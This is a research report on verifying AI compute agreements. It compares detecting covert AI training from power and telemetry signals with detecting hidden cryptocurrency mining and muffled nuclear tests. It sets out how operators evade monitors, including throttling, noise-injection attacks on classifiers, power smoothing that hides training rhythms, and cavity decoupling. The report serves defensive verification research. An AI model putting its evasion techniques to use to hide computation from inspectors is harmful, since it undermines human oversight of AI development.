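The type of work tested matters even more than the small number of alarms. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the alarm came during that time. Decode ran for less than half an hour and produced no alarms, but Kimpson calculates that its true rate could still be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour on each GPU, or 630,000 an hour across the site. The test day included no declared prefill. These data are therefore compatible with either almost no false alarms or an unmanageable number during the work that a busy inference centre does.

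As with telemetry flags, a verifier could wait for alarms to accumulate before investigating. A GPU that trained for months should trigger the alarm almost continuously, whereas the one false alarm lasted for a negligible share of the idle time. Waiting would not help if a declared workload were missing from the reference, because that workload could trigger alarms on thousands of chips for as long as it ran.

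### From one cable to a data centre

The signature-check study used a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Gargiulo and Kulp used much bigger models, but these still fitted on one GPU. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) shows that when a 70-billion-weight model trains on eight servers, power drops across all of them at regular intervals as the GPUs synchronise and pass on updated weights. These shared drops could make large-scale training easier to recognise than training on one chip, provided the operator isn't hiding it. Nobody has tested a cable probe on a multi-server system running disguised work.

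The probe may also not fit the hardware in large training clusters. The H200 in these experiments was a plug-in card with its own power cable, but many GPUs in those clusters sit on a shared circuit board, with no separate cable for a coil to enclose. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that realistic agreements will rarely let inspectors put sensors on individual GPUs, and that meters will more likely measure a whole rack or building about ten times a second. Such a meter would miss much of the detail that these classifiers use.

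The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither study tested disguises tuned against the detector. Such tuning had reduced detection the most in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry tests. Kimpson also left out diluted LoRA, the family on which the earlier classifiers had performed worst. The signature check detected every co-located run, but the run most similar to declared work scored only slightly above the alarm threshold. An operator with time to experiment might get below that threshold, though no one has measured the resources this would take.

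A broad declaration would also make the reference harder to maintain. The signature check covered three workloads from one small model, but a commercial provider may serve dozens of models to a changing mix of customers, and inspectors would have to record every kind of workload that results. Limiting each chip to a short list of declared models would leave less to record, but inspectors would have to return whenever the provider wanted to change the list.

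## Hidden cryptocurrency mining in tests and in the field

For more than a decade, people have secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Of the existing kinds of disguised computation, this is probably the most similar to covert AI training. Mining keeps processors busy for weeks or months, repeats one calculation, uses a lot of electricity and earns money only while it runs. Unlike disguised AI training, it has also been documented outside the laboratory.

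Many cryptocurrencies use a system called proof of work. A miner combines a list of recent transactions with a guess and runs both through a hash function, which turns them into an effectively random number. If the number is below a target, the miner earns new coins; otherwise, the miner guesses again. Miners have no shortcut, so their income depends on how many guesses their hardware can make. According to *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019), mining on ordinary hardware earns less than the electricity costs, but it can be very profitable if someone else pays the bill. Mining on a computer without its owner's permission is called cryptojacking. *SoK* (Tekiner, Acar and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the subject, points out that a cryptojacker's revenue is proportional to the time spent undetected, so staying hidden matters more than it does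 for many other kinds of malicious software.

### Counting events inside the processor

Modern processors contain hardware performance counters, which tally events such as completed instructions and failed attempts to find data in the chip's fastest memory. Engineers normally use them to tune software. A mining algorithm repeats the same sequence of operations, so it raises some of these counts far more than others.

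Gangwal and colleagues used this to recognise mining on two laptops. On each laptop, they made 50 recordings of mining each of 11 cryptocurrencies and 50 of running each of 11 demanding ordinary tasks, including video encoding, 3D rendering and molecular simulation. Each recording tracked 28 kinds of event, ten times a second, for 30 seconds. They trained a random forest on nine-tenths of the recordings and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits. The random forest was 100 per cent accurate on one laptop and 99.9 per cent on the other, and five seconds of data worked almost as well as 30. It also recognised Bitcoin mining programs that were not in its training data, because every program that mines a given currency has to run the same algorithm.

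The profiles worked on another machine with the same processor but were useless on a different processor. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier for AI training worked much better on unfamiliar chips.

None of these tests used miners set up to avoid detection. Gangwal and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not give up any mining speed, and they list deliberately restricted mining as a limitation of their method.

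A miner can also evade a monitor by moving to hardware that the monitor doesn't cover. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (2023) reports that counters on the main processor detected mining on that processor with 96 per cent accuracy but failed when the mining moved to the GPU. Adding readings from the GPU raised detection of GPU mining to 99.86 per cent. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) lists those readings as fan speed, temperature, power, memory use and utilisation, much the same on-chip telemetry that researchers later used to look for AI training. A verifier who monitored only GPUs would similarly miss work done on any other kind of AI chip in the building.

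### The magnetic signature of a mining GPU

In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for mining from outside the machine, using a $3 sensor attached to the computer's case to pick up the magnetic field around the GPU's power lines. They decided against the GPU's built-in power readings partly because those were too slow and partly because an intruder who controlled the software might alter them.

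Mining has a rhythm that they could predict. A GPU fills its processing units with a batch of hashes, works through them and loads the next batch, and each new batch produces a small peak in the magnetic signal. The number of peaks per second is

f = H/n

where H is the number of hashes per second and n is the number in a batch. The GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming GPU, has 28 processing units with room for about 800 hashes each, so n is 22,400. At 33 million hashes per second, f comes to about 1,473, and the sensor did record a distinct peak at around 1,500 cycles per second. Over 14 GPU models, the predictions were off by 4.5 per cent on average.

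When the detector searched a range of frequencies specific to each GPU, it flagged 98.6 per cent of one-second mining traces, with an average false-alarm rate of 0.31 per cent. Searching the same broad range on every GPU lowered detection to 90 per cent and raised the false-alarm rate to 2.42 per cent. A verifier couldn't calculate the frequency of AI training steps from the hardware alone, because the length of a step depends on the model and batch sizes, which the operator chooses.

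The permitted work in this test was reasonably challenging. Of the 80 tasks, 36 kept the GPU more than 99 per cent busy, so the detector could not rely on high utilisation. Thirteen of the 80 were AI training, which counted as permitted work in this test.

Detection was worse on unfamiliar hardware. A detector trained on one GPU model and tested on the other 13 flagged 83.3 per cent of mining traces on average and 49 per cent in the worst case. Even the worst rate might be enough to catch a miner that runs for days. At one trace per second, the miner would trigger about 42,000 flags a day, while a GPU doing permitted work would trigger about 460 at the average false-alarm rate of 0.53 per cent. This comparison would not hold if most false flags came from a few harmless programs that always look like mining.

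Xiao and colleagues then tested their detector on miners modified to avoid detection. Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that antivirus software won't recognise it, had almost no effect, since the chip still had to do the same work. Throttling, in which the miner pauses periodically, left the detection rate above 81 per cent until the miner had lost more than three-quarters of its speed. Detection fell below 50 per cent when mining ran alongside very demanding graphics programs, but this also slowed the miner by more than three-quarters. They also tried three disguises aimed specifically at their detector. It flagged two of them at least 99 per cent of the time and the third 70.6 per cent of the time. The third is the most worrying for a defender because they judged that it would still leave a reasonable profit.

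### Detecting miners that slow down

Throttling is a bigger problem for detectors that only measure how hard a processor is working. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a detector for cloud servers that instead watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or to let another program run. They reasoned that a miner's pattern of calls stays much the same when the miner slows down.

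They tested it on 123 samples of real mining malware, with web servers and databases as the permitted work, and limited the miners to four levels of processor use. They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate, D, with the precision, P, meaning the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2PD/(P + D)

CryptoGuard scored about 98 per cent at every level. A rival detector based on processor use also scored 98 per cent at the two higher levels but fell to 33.3 per cent at the two lower ones. If half of the test programs were miners and the score was an average over both classes, a detector that labelled every program harmless would score 33.3 per cent. The rival may therefore have missed all the heavily throttled miners.

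The 98 per cent figure includes precision, so it is not a detection rate and would be far lower at a site where miners were rare.

The samples also had limited variety, since 100 of the 123 came from one malware family. For the stage that identifies suspicious machines, Park and colleagues trained the detector on the first part of each five-minute recording and tested it on the last part, so every miner in the test was also in the training data. They acknowledge that disguises more advanced than throttling could defeat the detector.

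CryptoGuard doesn't use physical signals, so its success against throttling is weak evidence that a power sensor would do as well. *MagTracer* is better evidence, and its results under throttling were good but weaker. CryptoGuard's results do suggest that a monitor inside the operating system can recognise slowed-down work, provided the operating system is trustworthy. Park and colleagues assume that the malware does not try to gain higher privileges on the machine. A cloud company might be able to enforce this on its tenants, but an outside verifier could not enforce it on the machine's owner.

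System calls also reveal more than a power trace. CryptoGuard examines the names of files that suspicious programs open, and an AI company might refuse to share such details with a foreign inspectorate. The monitoring also raised processor use on a nearly idle machine from 0.29 to 0.35 per cent, but busy server programs used about 11 per cent more processor time with it switched on.

### Why laboratory results can mislead

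Researchers have also tried to use performance counters to detect malware in general, with much less success than Gangwal and colleagues had with mining. In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) argued that the counts do not reliably show whether a program is harmless or malicious. In a later version (2021), they ran 962 harmless and 962 malicious programs. The best of their six classifiers had an F1 score of about 85 per cent, four others scored between 75 and 84 per cent, and one scored 14 per cent.

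Part of the explanation is how researchers had tested earlier detectors. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zhou's group compared the usual method with a more realistic one, which tested detectors on programs absent from the training data. Hardware also limits detectors, because a processor can count only a few kinds of event at once, typically four on Intel chips and six on AMD chips.

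Mining is also easier to detect than malware in general, because it is a particular computation, whereas malware is defined by its purpose. The same encryption routine can protect a company's files or hold them to ransom. Telling training from inference is more like detecting mining in this respect, since training and inference involve different computations. But if an agreement permitted some training runs and forbade others, the verifier would also have to know who had authorised each run, which hardware counters don't record.

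Counter-based detectors are also vulnerable to deliberate evasion. Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020), in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced a published noise injection attack on two classifiers. The attack reduced the share of flags that were correct from 76 to 54 per cent for one classifier and from 72 to 51 per cent for the other. Half the programs in the test set were malicious, so the flags became little better than guesses. The attacker did not need to see inside the detector, because they could build an imitation of it from its classifications of many programs. Keeping a classifier's code secret may not prevent evasion if an operator can find out which workloads it flags.

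One response is to make the detector unpredictable. *RHMD* (Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2017) proposed a detector that switches at random among several different ones, so an attacker can't tell which to evade. Kuruvila and colleagues used a similar approach against the noise injection attack and recovered 99.4 per cent of the original accuracy, which was only about 76 per cent. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh instead propose adding random noise to the detector's own calculations.

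Switching should be particularly useful against work that lasts a long time. Suppose a disguise fools nine out of ten detectors and the verifier picks one at random for each check. The chance that the disguise survives a single check is 0.9, but the chance that it survives 30 is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A training run lasting months would face thousands of checks, while malware that does its damage in a few seconds might face only one. But repeated checks also make false alarms more likely, because a harmless program that only one of the ten detectors misjudges will eventually trigger an alarm.

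Switching randomly between detectors doesn't stop a disguise that fools all of them. Zeraatkar and colleagues report that later work on RHMD assumed an attacker without inside knowledge, and that an attacker who knew the detectors could in theory evade them with effort proportional to the number of detectors. Randomisation therefore makes disguise harder for an operator who knows the detectors, but doesn't rule it out.

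### What investigators have found

Concealed mining has been routine outside the laboratory. In *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild*, Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues (2018) visited the million most popular websites and found that about one in 500 started mining on visitors' computers as soon as the page opened. The mining software had a built-in throttling option that website owners could use without special skill. Musch and colleagues estimated that individual miners earned between a few cents and $340 a day.

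Tekiner and colleagues drew on 42 research papers, 45 major attacks and about 26,000 samples of mining software, and found techniques that included limiting processor use and disguising code. Gangwal and colleagues mention miners that stop when the victim is using the computer and others that hide inside legitimate programs. Of the 123 samples that Park and colleagues ran, 40 set the operating system to restart them if someone removed them. The cryptojacker WatchDog operated for two years before anyone detected it.

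Tekiner and colleagues explain how two hidden miners were discovered, and neither discovery involved physical signals. The US Department of Defense learned of one on its servers through a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. A security company found the other at an Italian bank after noticing unusual network traffic. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a verifier should not rely on sensors alone.

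Some of the miners were insiders. Tekiner and colleagues cite the arrest of several scientists at Russia's nuclear weapons research centre, in the closed city of Sarov, for putting mining software on its servers. Copos and Peisert were prompted to study power monitoring by a 2014 case in which researchers had mined on a US National Science Foundation machine. Both groups of miners had legitimate access to powerful computers and used it for undeclared work, as a dishonest cloud tenant might.

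Miners who steal electricity rather than computing time have to avoid detection by the utility, which can compare the energy a local transformer supplies with the total on its customers' meters. Suppose the transformer supplies 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a month, the meters record 38,000, and 2,000 are lost in the wires. The missing 10,000 kilowatt-hours equal a continuous load of about 14 kilowatts, and inspectors have only a few streets to search. Throttling or varying the load would not help the thief, because the comparison uses total energy.

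This method detects electricity theft, regardless of what the electricity is used for. A cryptocurrency mine that pays for all its electricity creates no gap between the meter readings, and neither would an AI company that secretly trained a model on electricity it had bought. To apply the same idea to AI, a verifier would have to compare the metered energy with the energy the declared work should have used, which is much harder to determine than a sum of meter readings.

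### The miners nobody has counted

Concealment eventually failed in every case in this record. The 45 major attacks in Tekiner and colleagues' survey could be 90 per cent of a total of 50, or 10 per cent of a total of 450. The survey would look the same either way, so we can't calculate a detection rate from it.

The same problem affects the data that researchers use to build detectors. Park and colleagues took their samples from a collection of known malware, so neither their training data nor their test could include a miner that no one had caught. Musch and colleagues began their search with signs such as unusually high processor use, which makes quiet miners easier to miss. They partly corrected for this by extracting recognisable features from the miners they found and looking for the same features on other sites. The age of the samples also matters, since 85 per cent of the mining samples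 in one of Tekiner and colleagues' two datasets dated from 2018.

Two independent searches of the same computers would give a rough estimate of how many miners remain hidden. Suppose a search of network traffic finds 40 miners, a search using power sensors finds 30, and ten appear in both. The power search found a quarter of the miners in the network search. If it also found a quarter of all the miners, there were 120, and the two searches together missed half of them. This estimate will be too low if miners that are hard to find by one method are also hard to find by the other, which is likely when the same skilled people hide both signals. AI verifiers could use the same method, but with very few violations to count, the estimate would be extremely uncertain.

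WatchDog went undetected for two years, which shows that mining can stay hidden from ordinary corporate security for a long time. This case doesn't show how common this is, or how well WatchDog would have evaded an instrument designed to find it.

### Where the comparison with AI training fails

Mining is easier to divide than training. Miners usually join a pool, which pays each of them for partial results. In an example from Musch and colleagues, a computer reports about one hash in 256, and the pool credits each report as 256 hashes. A thousand computers running at a tenth of their normal speed therefore earn as much as a hundred running at full speed, and they don't have to communicate or finish at the same time. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, and one slow chip can hold up the rest. An operator would find it very hard to scatter such a run over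 thousands of unrelated machines, so a verifier can look for large groups of linked chips behaving alike.

A miner cannot change the calculation, because the currency's network rejects any answer that doesn't come from the agreed algorithm. Sermchaiwong notes in *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) that changing that algorithm means revising the currency's rules. Gangwal and colleagues add that a new currency has to make its algorithm public before it can acquire any value, which gives defenders time to record its signature. AI developers, by contrast, can alter their training method, keep the new one private and still end up with a useful model. The near-perfect results for undisguised mining are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would recognise an unfamiliar way of training.

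The defenders' confidence also depends heavily on the assumption that miners want to make a profit. Gangwal and colleagues assume that miners won't sacrifice speed, and Xiao and colleagues accept lower detection under heavy throttling because mining that slowly would not be profitable. A commercial AI developer might also be unwilling to lose speed, but a state that wanted a particular model for military reasons might accept the loss.

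A state could also spend far more on disguise than these miners could. Musch and colleagues estimated that the most successful website miner earned about $124,000 a year, which would not pay for many engineers. A well-funded operator could probably develop better techniques than the mostly cheap ones that investigators have seen in the field.

The biggest difference is who controls the computer. A cryptojacker is an intruder, or an employee acting without permission, so the owner has good reason to install detectors, share logs and remove the miner. A cloud company looking for covert training by a tenant is in a similar position. When the owner is hiding the work, the verifier loses that cooperation and has to get trustworthy readings from a building the owner controls.

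## How working AI data centres alter their own power signals

A verifier who can't put a sensor on every chip may have to rely on meters that cover whole rows of machines or whole buildings. Training and inference can look very different at that level, but many data centres blur the difference for reasons unrelated to cheating. They run many jobs behind one meter, and some deliberately smooth their power draw to protect equipment and the electricity grid. A training site with an honest operator can therefore produce a nearly flat power trace.

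### Training and inference at scale

Microsoft researchers made an influential comparison in 2023 in POLCA, a study of how to fit more AI servers under an existing power limit. The published version, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), gives these figures for production clusters, as shares of the power set aside for each cluster.

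| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest power | 97% | 79% |
| Largest change within two seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Usual pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term variations |

Power draw swings during training because the GPUs compute together and then pause together to exchange results. On a single server, the pauses cut GPU power to between 20 and 75 per cent of its rated level, depending on the model. Inference servers also draw sharp spikes of power when they read a prompt, but requests reach servers at different times, so the spikes largely average out across a cluster.

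Power swings have grown with the size of training runs. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes readings from a large job on H100 racks, in which most of the variation in power repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create similar patterns.

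*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of H100 servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, recorded ten times a second. The team fine-tuned a language model and trained an image generator on up to 64 GPUs. In both cases, the power fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the GPUs' power draw rises and falls together. During image-generator training on 64 GPUs, power draw varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The recordings are public as *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), so other researchers can test detectors on them.

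The laboratory also produced power profiles for whole facilities, but these are simulations in one-minute steps. One site ran training and fine-tuning, and the other ran inference. Both followed a daily cycle at moderate levels of use, because people submit training jobs and chatbot questions at similar times of day. With both sites 60 per cent busy, peak power over a year was 1.54 times the average at the training site and 1.52 times at the inference site. A billing meter, which records even less often, would give a verifier very little basis for telling the two sites apart.

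### When many jobs share a meter

Adding jobs together hides each one unless they move in step. Suppose a site runs N equal jobs, and the power of each has a standard deviation of s. If the jobs rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the total is

N × s

If they are independent, it is only

√N × s

If a hundred jobs each varied by 0.4 megawatts, their combined power draw would vary by 40 megawatts if they rose and fell in step, but by only about 4 if they varied independently. At a site drawing 100 megawatts, that would reduce the variation from 40 to about 4 per cent of the total.

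Fischer, Alden and colleagues tested this in *Data Center Developments for Flexible Generation Dispatch*, using real recordings of racks training AI models and artificial recordings modelled on them. The swings in the total ranged from 12 to 50 per cent, depending on how the jobs overlapped. Operators can also encourage the cancellation by scheduling the start of waiting jobs so that their swings partly offset one another, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes. This requires no extra equipment.

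One enormous training run gets much less of this averaging because its GPUs have to stay synchronised, though they are not perfectly aligned. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) found that power peaks in different racks of a Meta data centre were milliseconds apart. That would hardly affect a cycle lasting a second, but it could blur the much briefer dips that a current probe picks up on a single GPU's cable. A building's meter is therefore better suited to finding a frontier training run than a small fine-tuning job among many others.

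### Why operators smooth their power

Power stations can't follow swings this fast. According to NVIDIA, generators take between one minute and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings can make the problem worse, because turbine shafts and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up an oscillation. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida drove oscillations of about 200 megawatts until its operators took it out of service. The incident caused no serious disruption, but they warn that the power draw of a large training job could swing by much more.

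Utilities may limit how quickly a data centre's power demand can change and how much it can oscillate at particular frequencies. Jensen and colleagues report that some new data centres were not approved because of the instability that training could cause. Operators facing this obstacle may have to smooth their power demand to get connected to the grid.

### How smoothing works and what it costs

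An operator can fill dips in power draw by running extra, usually useless calculations on the GPU whenever the main job is less active. Microsoft built a system called Firefly that does this. Meta uses another at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, a recent NVIDIA model. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar approach for real training jobs.

The GB200 also has built-in power smoothing, which can limit how fast the chip's power rises and falls and stop it from dropping below a set floor while a job runs. This feature wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected lifetime reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle estimates that it lasts one to two years and calls the feature impractical in the long term.

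Energy storage avoids the useless work by absorbing the swings in a battery or capacitor. Its disadvantages are price, space and wear from constant charging.

| Method | Effect on power | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation, Choukse and colleagues | Fills the dips | Under 5% of training speed, plus wasted energy | Real GPUs |
| Extra computation, Ardestani and colleagues | Removed the training pulses completely | Under 3% of training speed, plus wasted energy | Region-scale training cluster |
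| GB200 power floor, Choukse and colleagues | Leaves possible swings of at least 20% of the chip's rated power | 10.5% more energy | Energy cost simulated from a real training trace |
| Rack battery, Jensen and colleagues | Spread a sudden 80% drop over tens of seconds | Extra equipment and battery wear | 10-kilowatt prototype |

The Meta result matters most for verification because it comes from a working cluster of the size that a treaty would cover. It shows that a company with no intention of hiding anything can remove the most obvious sign of large-scale training while losing a few per cent of training speed. The routine power readings from Meta's racks are averages over one second, so a faster instrument might still detect traces of training.

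### Looking for training from outside the chips

The most detailed study of detection at this level is *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which uses simulated traces throughout. Its detector looks for the rhythm of training steps, about one a second. A simple search for a fixed frequency fails because the rhythm drifts as chips heat up or networks become congested. The detector instead divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and finds the slowly changing frequency that stands out most across them. It scores each possible path through the frames as

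V = (C − J) / 36

C is the total contrast along the path. The contrast in each frame is how far the power at the chosen frequency exceeds the typical level, on a logarithmic scale. J is the number of frequency steps the path moves. A steady or gently drifting rhythm scores highly, while a path that jumps between random peaks loses most of its score.

When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The fixed-frequency search found 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady but only 59 per cent when it drifted slightly. The detector checks 288 five-minute windows a day, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day on each meter. With one meter per building, these would be far easier to investigate than the thousands of alarms an hour that sensors on every GPU might produce.

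But the sensors already in data centres may be too slow for this. In the simulation, the meter had to take a reading at least twice a second and average over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32 per cent. Meta's racks average over one second and log the result every few seconds, and Patel and colleagues received row-level readings every two seconds. Meta's power supplies do take a reading every tenth of a second, but the racks log only the average, so a verifier would probably need its own meter to keep the faster readings.

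Some loads other than training also draw power in a regular rhythm. The paper tested three more elaborate classifiers on five simulated loads that were not training, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts and a power controller switching up and down. Every classifier labelled each of the five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. On a real A100, the card's own power management produced a pulse in the range the detector searches. Controllers on separate cards should act independently, so their combined pulse across N cards would grow only with √N, while that of a synchronised training run grows with N. Regular batches of inference would not weaken relative to training in this way, so the Uptime Institute's clean distinction between training and inference looks too simple.

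The paper also tested eight families of disguise. Only one, varying the amount of work in each training step, often evaded the detector. In its strongest form it hid 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In a small test with real training, this disguise required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

Filling the low-power phases, the disguise most like Meta's smoothing, never hid the training run from the detector in the simulation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated site also ran several small training jobs with no disguise, and their power swings could have set off the detector after the main run's had been smoothed. The paper also modelled equipment that filters out part of the signal before it reaches the meter. Filtering out half the signal made almost no difference, but filtering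 out nearly all of it cut detection to roughly half. The paper did not model a battery large enough to flatten the load entirely.

### Measuring on the other side of the smoothing

If most large training sites smooth their power draw, a lack of swings is only weak evidence that a site is running inference. The smoothing method determines what a verifier can still recover.

The original signal still exists between a battery and the chips it supplies. Jensen and colleagues point out that if the battery is at the edge of a site, a meter inside the site would still record the swings from each rack. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggests that the verifier could also meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. Like a household battery, a site's battery can hide when power is used but not much of the total used over weeks.

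Placing meters closer to the GPUs requires more of them. Meta's site has 60 main switchboards. Below them are panels that can each supply about four GPU racks, so covering all 83,000 GPUs would take roughly 600 panel meters. That is far fewer than one sensor per GPU, but a panel meter would still miss the power swings if the batteries were inside the racks.

Extra computation is harder to separate from the main job because both run on the same chip, so even a probe on the GPU's cable measures their sum. Small, rapid differences between real training steps and useless filler might still show in that signal, but this is a guess. Gargiulo and Kulp tested training diluted with inference, which is a different kind of added work.

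Filler also makes total energy use weaker evidence of how much computing a data centre has done. Meta's smoothing program can draw nearly 800 watts on each GPU, so running it at full power on all 83,000 GPUs would draw about 66 megawatts without doing useful work. Verifiers would greatly overestimate the work done if they counted that energy as computing, but they might overlook real work if they accepted the operator's word that it was filler.

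Records of the smoothing could help to settle this, but only if the operator couldn't alter them. They might include logs of when the filler ran, the power settings on each chip and the charge level of each battery. The GB200 also has a built-in counter that tracks how much of the smoothing feature's limited life the operator has used. Heavy use at a site that had declared only inference would be worth questioning, since ordinary inference needs smoothing much less. These points are inferred from how the equipment works.

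No published study appears to have tested a workload detector on real hardware with power smoothing on. The engineering papers test whether smoothing meets grid requirements, and the detection papers mostly study chips without it. A direct test would run training and inference on the same cluster, with smoothing on and off, and record power at the chip, rack and building simultaneously. A planned follow-up to the facility simulation would measure training on many GPUs with an external meter, but the team does not yet have the hardware.

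## Concealment and detection in arms control

Nuclear inspectors monitor states that own the site, employ the staff and can spend years disguising their activities. Their work is therefore more like that of an AI verifier facing a hostile government than that of a company looking for cryptocurrency miners on its own servers. Instruments have become very good at detecting large nuclear explosions and tiny traces of uranium, but inspectors missed most of a weapons programme because they had no right to inspect the places where it was carried out.

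### Muffling a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that monitors compliance, reports that 307 of 337 planned facilities are operating. They monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves, and test the air for radioactive material.

The most serious proposal for evading such a network dates from 1959. If a bomb explodes in a large underground cavity, most of its energy raises the pressure of the gas inside, so the surrounding rock shakes less. Seismologists call this decoupling. They measure it by the decoupling factor, D:

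apparent yield = true yield / D

Yield is the energy of the explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. With a D of 10, a 1,000-ton explosion would register on a distant seismometer as a 100-ton one.

Early estimates of D were high. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* calculated a factor of about 300, though it compared explosions in two different kinds of rock. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* started from a prediction of about 100 and confirmed that the effect was real using chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine.

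The United States then tried it with nuclear explosions in a Mississippi salt dome. The first, Salmon, had a yield of 5,300 tons and left a cavity, where the 380-ton Sterling explosion took place in 1966. According to the US National Research Council's 2012 assessment, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the measured factor was about 70, compared with a forecast of about 125. Sterling therefore looked like an explosion of about 5.4 tons.

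No later nuclear test has matched that result. In 1976, the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear device with a yield of 8,000 to 10,000 tons of TNT in a cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small to muffle the explosion fully, so it reduced the seismic signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion, and news reports at the time identified it as a muffled nuclear test. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling later gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, roughly four times too high, so an evader relying on them would have expected a much weaker signal.

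### What the monitoring network can catch

For a test in hard rock in a geologically stable region, the National Research Council relates seismic magnitude, m, to apparent yield, Y, in thousands of tons:

m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

In 2007, the network's main seismic stations had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a magnitude 3.4 explosion in Asia, Europe and North Africa, which corresponds to a yield of about 90 tons. Someone planning a secret test would want a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, which means staying near magnitude 3.0, or about 35 tons. The National Research Council points out that the risk of detection grows with every test. If the chances are independent, an evader with a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection in one test has a 73 per cent chance over three tests and a 35 per cent chance over ten. States have historically needed several tests to gain confidence in a weapon.

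Muffling would let larger explosions escape detection, but it works less well at high frequencies. In one calculation for a 10,000-ton explosion, muffling weakened the vibrations by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 at ten cycles per second. Nearby stations can pick up these faster vibrations, which fade before they reach distant ones. A current probe may have a similar advantage over slower GPU telemetry because it can pick up faster changes.

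Besides hiding the seismic signal, the state would have to dispose of the excavated material unnoticed, keep everyone involved quiet and prevent ground movements that radar satellites could detect. The bomb might also be stronger than planned, and radioactive gas could escape. The National Research Council found that xenon may be detectable off-site after at least half of tests near 1,000 tons or larger, even when experienced states conduct them. These risks are partly independent, so suppressing one signal doesn't suppress the others.

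A state could also try to hide a nuclear test among the explosions at a busy mine. Mining companies usually set off many small charges in sequence, whereas a nuclear bomb releases its energy all at once, so the signals differ. Frequent blasting also gives seismologists many recordings of normal activity there. The committee concluded that this method could hide a test of at most about 50 tons and had become less credible since 2002. An AI verifier could likewise use recordings of permitted work as a baseline, provided that work is as repetitive as mining.

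The committee considered muffling and mine blasts credible disguises only for tests with yields below a few thousand tons worldwide, and below a few hundred tons at well-monitored places. It then asked what a state could gain from tests small enough to hide.

| Yield | Could a state hide it? | What a state with long testing experience might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Probably | Safety checks and help with existing designs |
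| 1–100 tons | Sometimes, depending on the place | Some low-yield weapons |
| 100–1,000 tons | Possibly, with muffling | Tests of improved designs |
| 1,000–10,000 tons | Unlikely | More advanced low-yield weapons |
| Over 10,000 tons | No | New types of strategic weapon |

The main drawback of the disguise is therefore that the test has to be small, which limits what the tester can learn. The treaty forbids even the smallest explosion, but the committee judged the monitoring by whether it could detect tests that would change the military balance. It concluded that Russia and China would need several tests with yields in the thousands of tons to deploy strategic weapons unlike those they had already tested, and that such tests would probably be detectable. The argument is weaker for a new nuclear state, which might gain a lot from a single test and accept the risk of exposure.

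### An alarm that nobody could follow up

Near the limit of detection, states can dispute whether a nuclear test took place. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it. China called the charge groundless. A US official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

The formula above gives a yield of about 20 tons for an ordinary explosion of that magnitude. The National Research Council expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, which lies beneath China's former test site at Lop Nur. A muffled explosion of 400 to 800 tons could therefore have produced the same magnitude. These figures are rough, since no one has measured the factor for a nuclear explosion in hard rock, and they don't show that an explosion took place.

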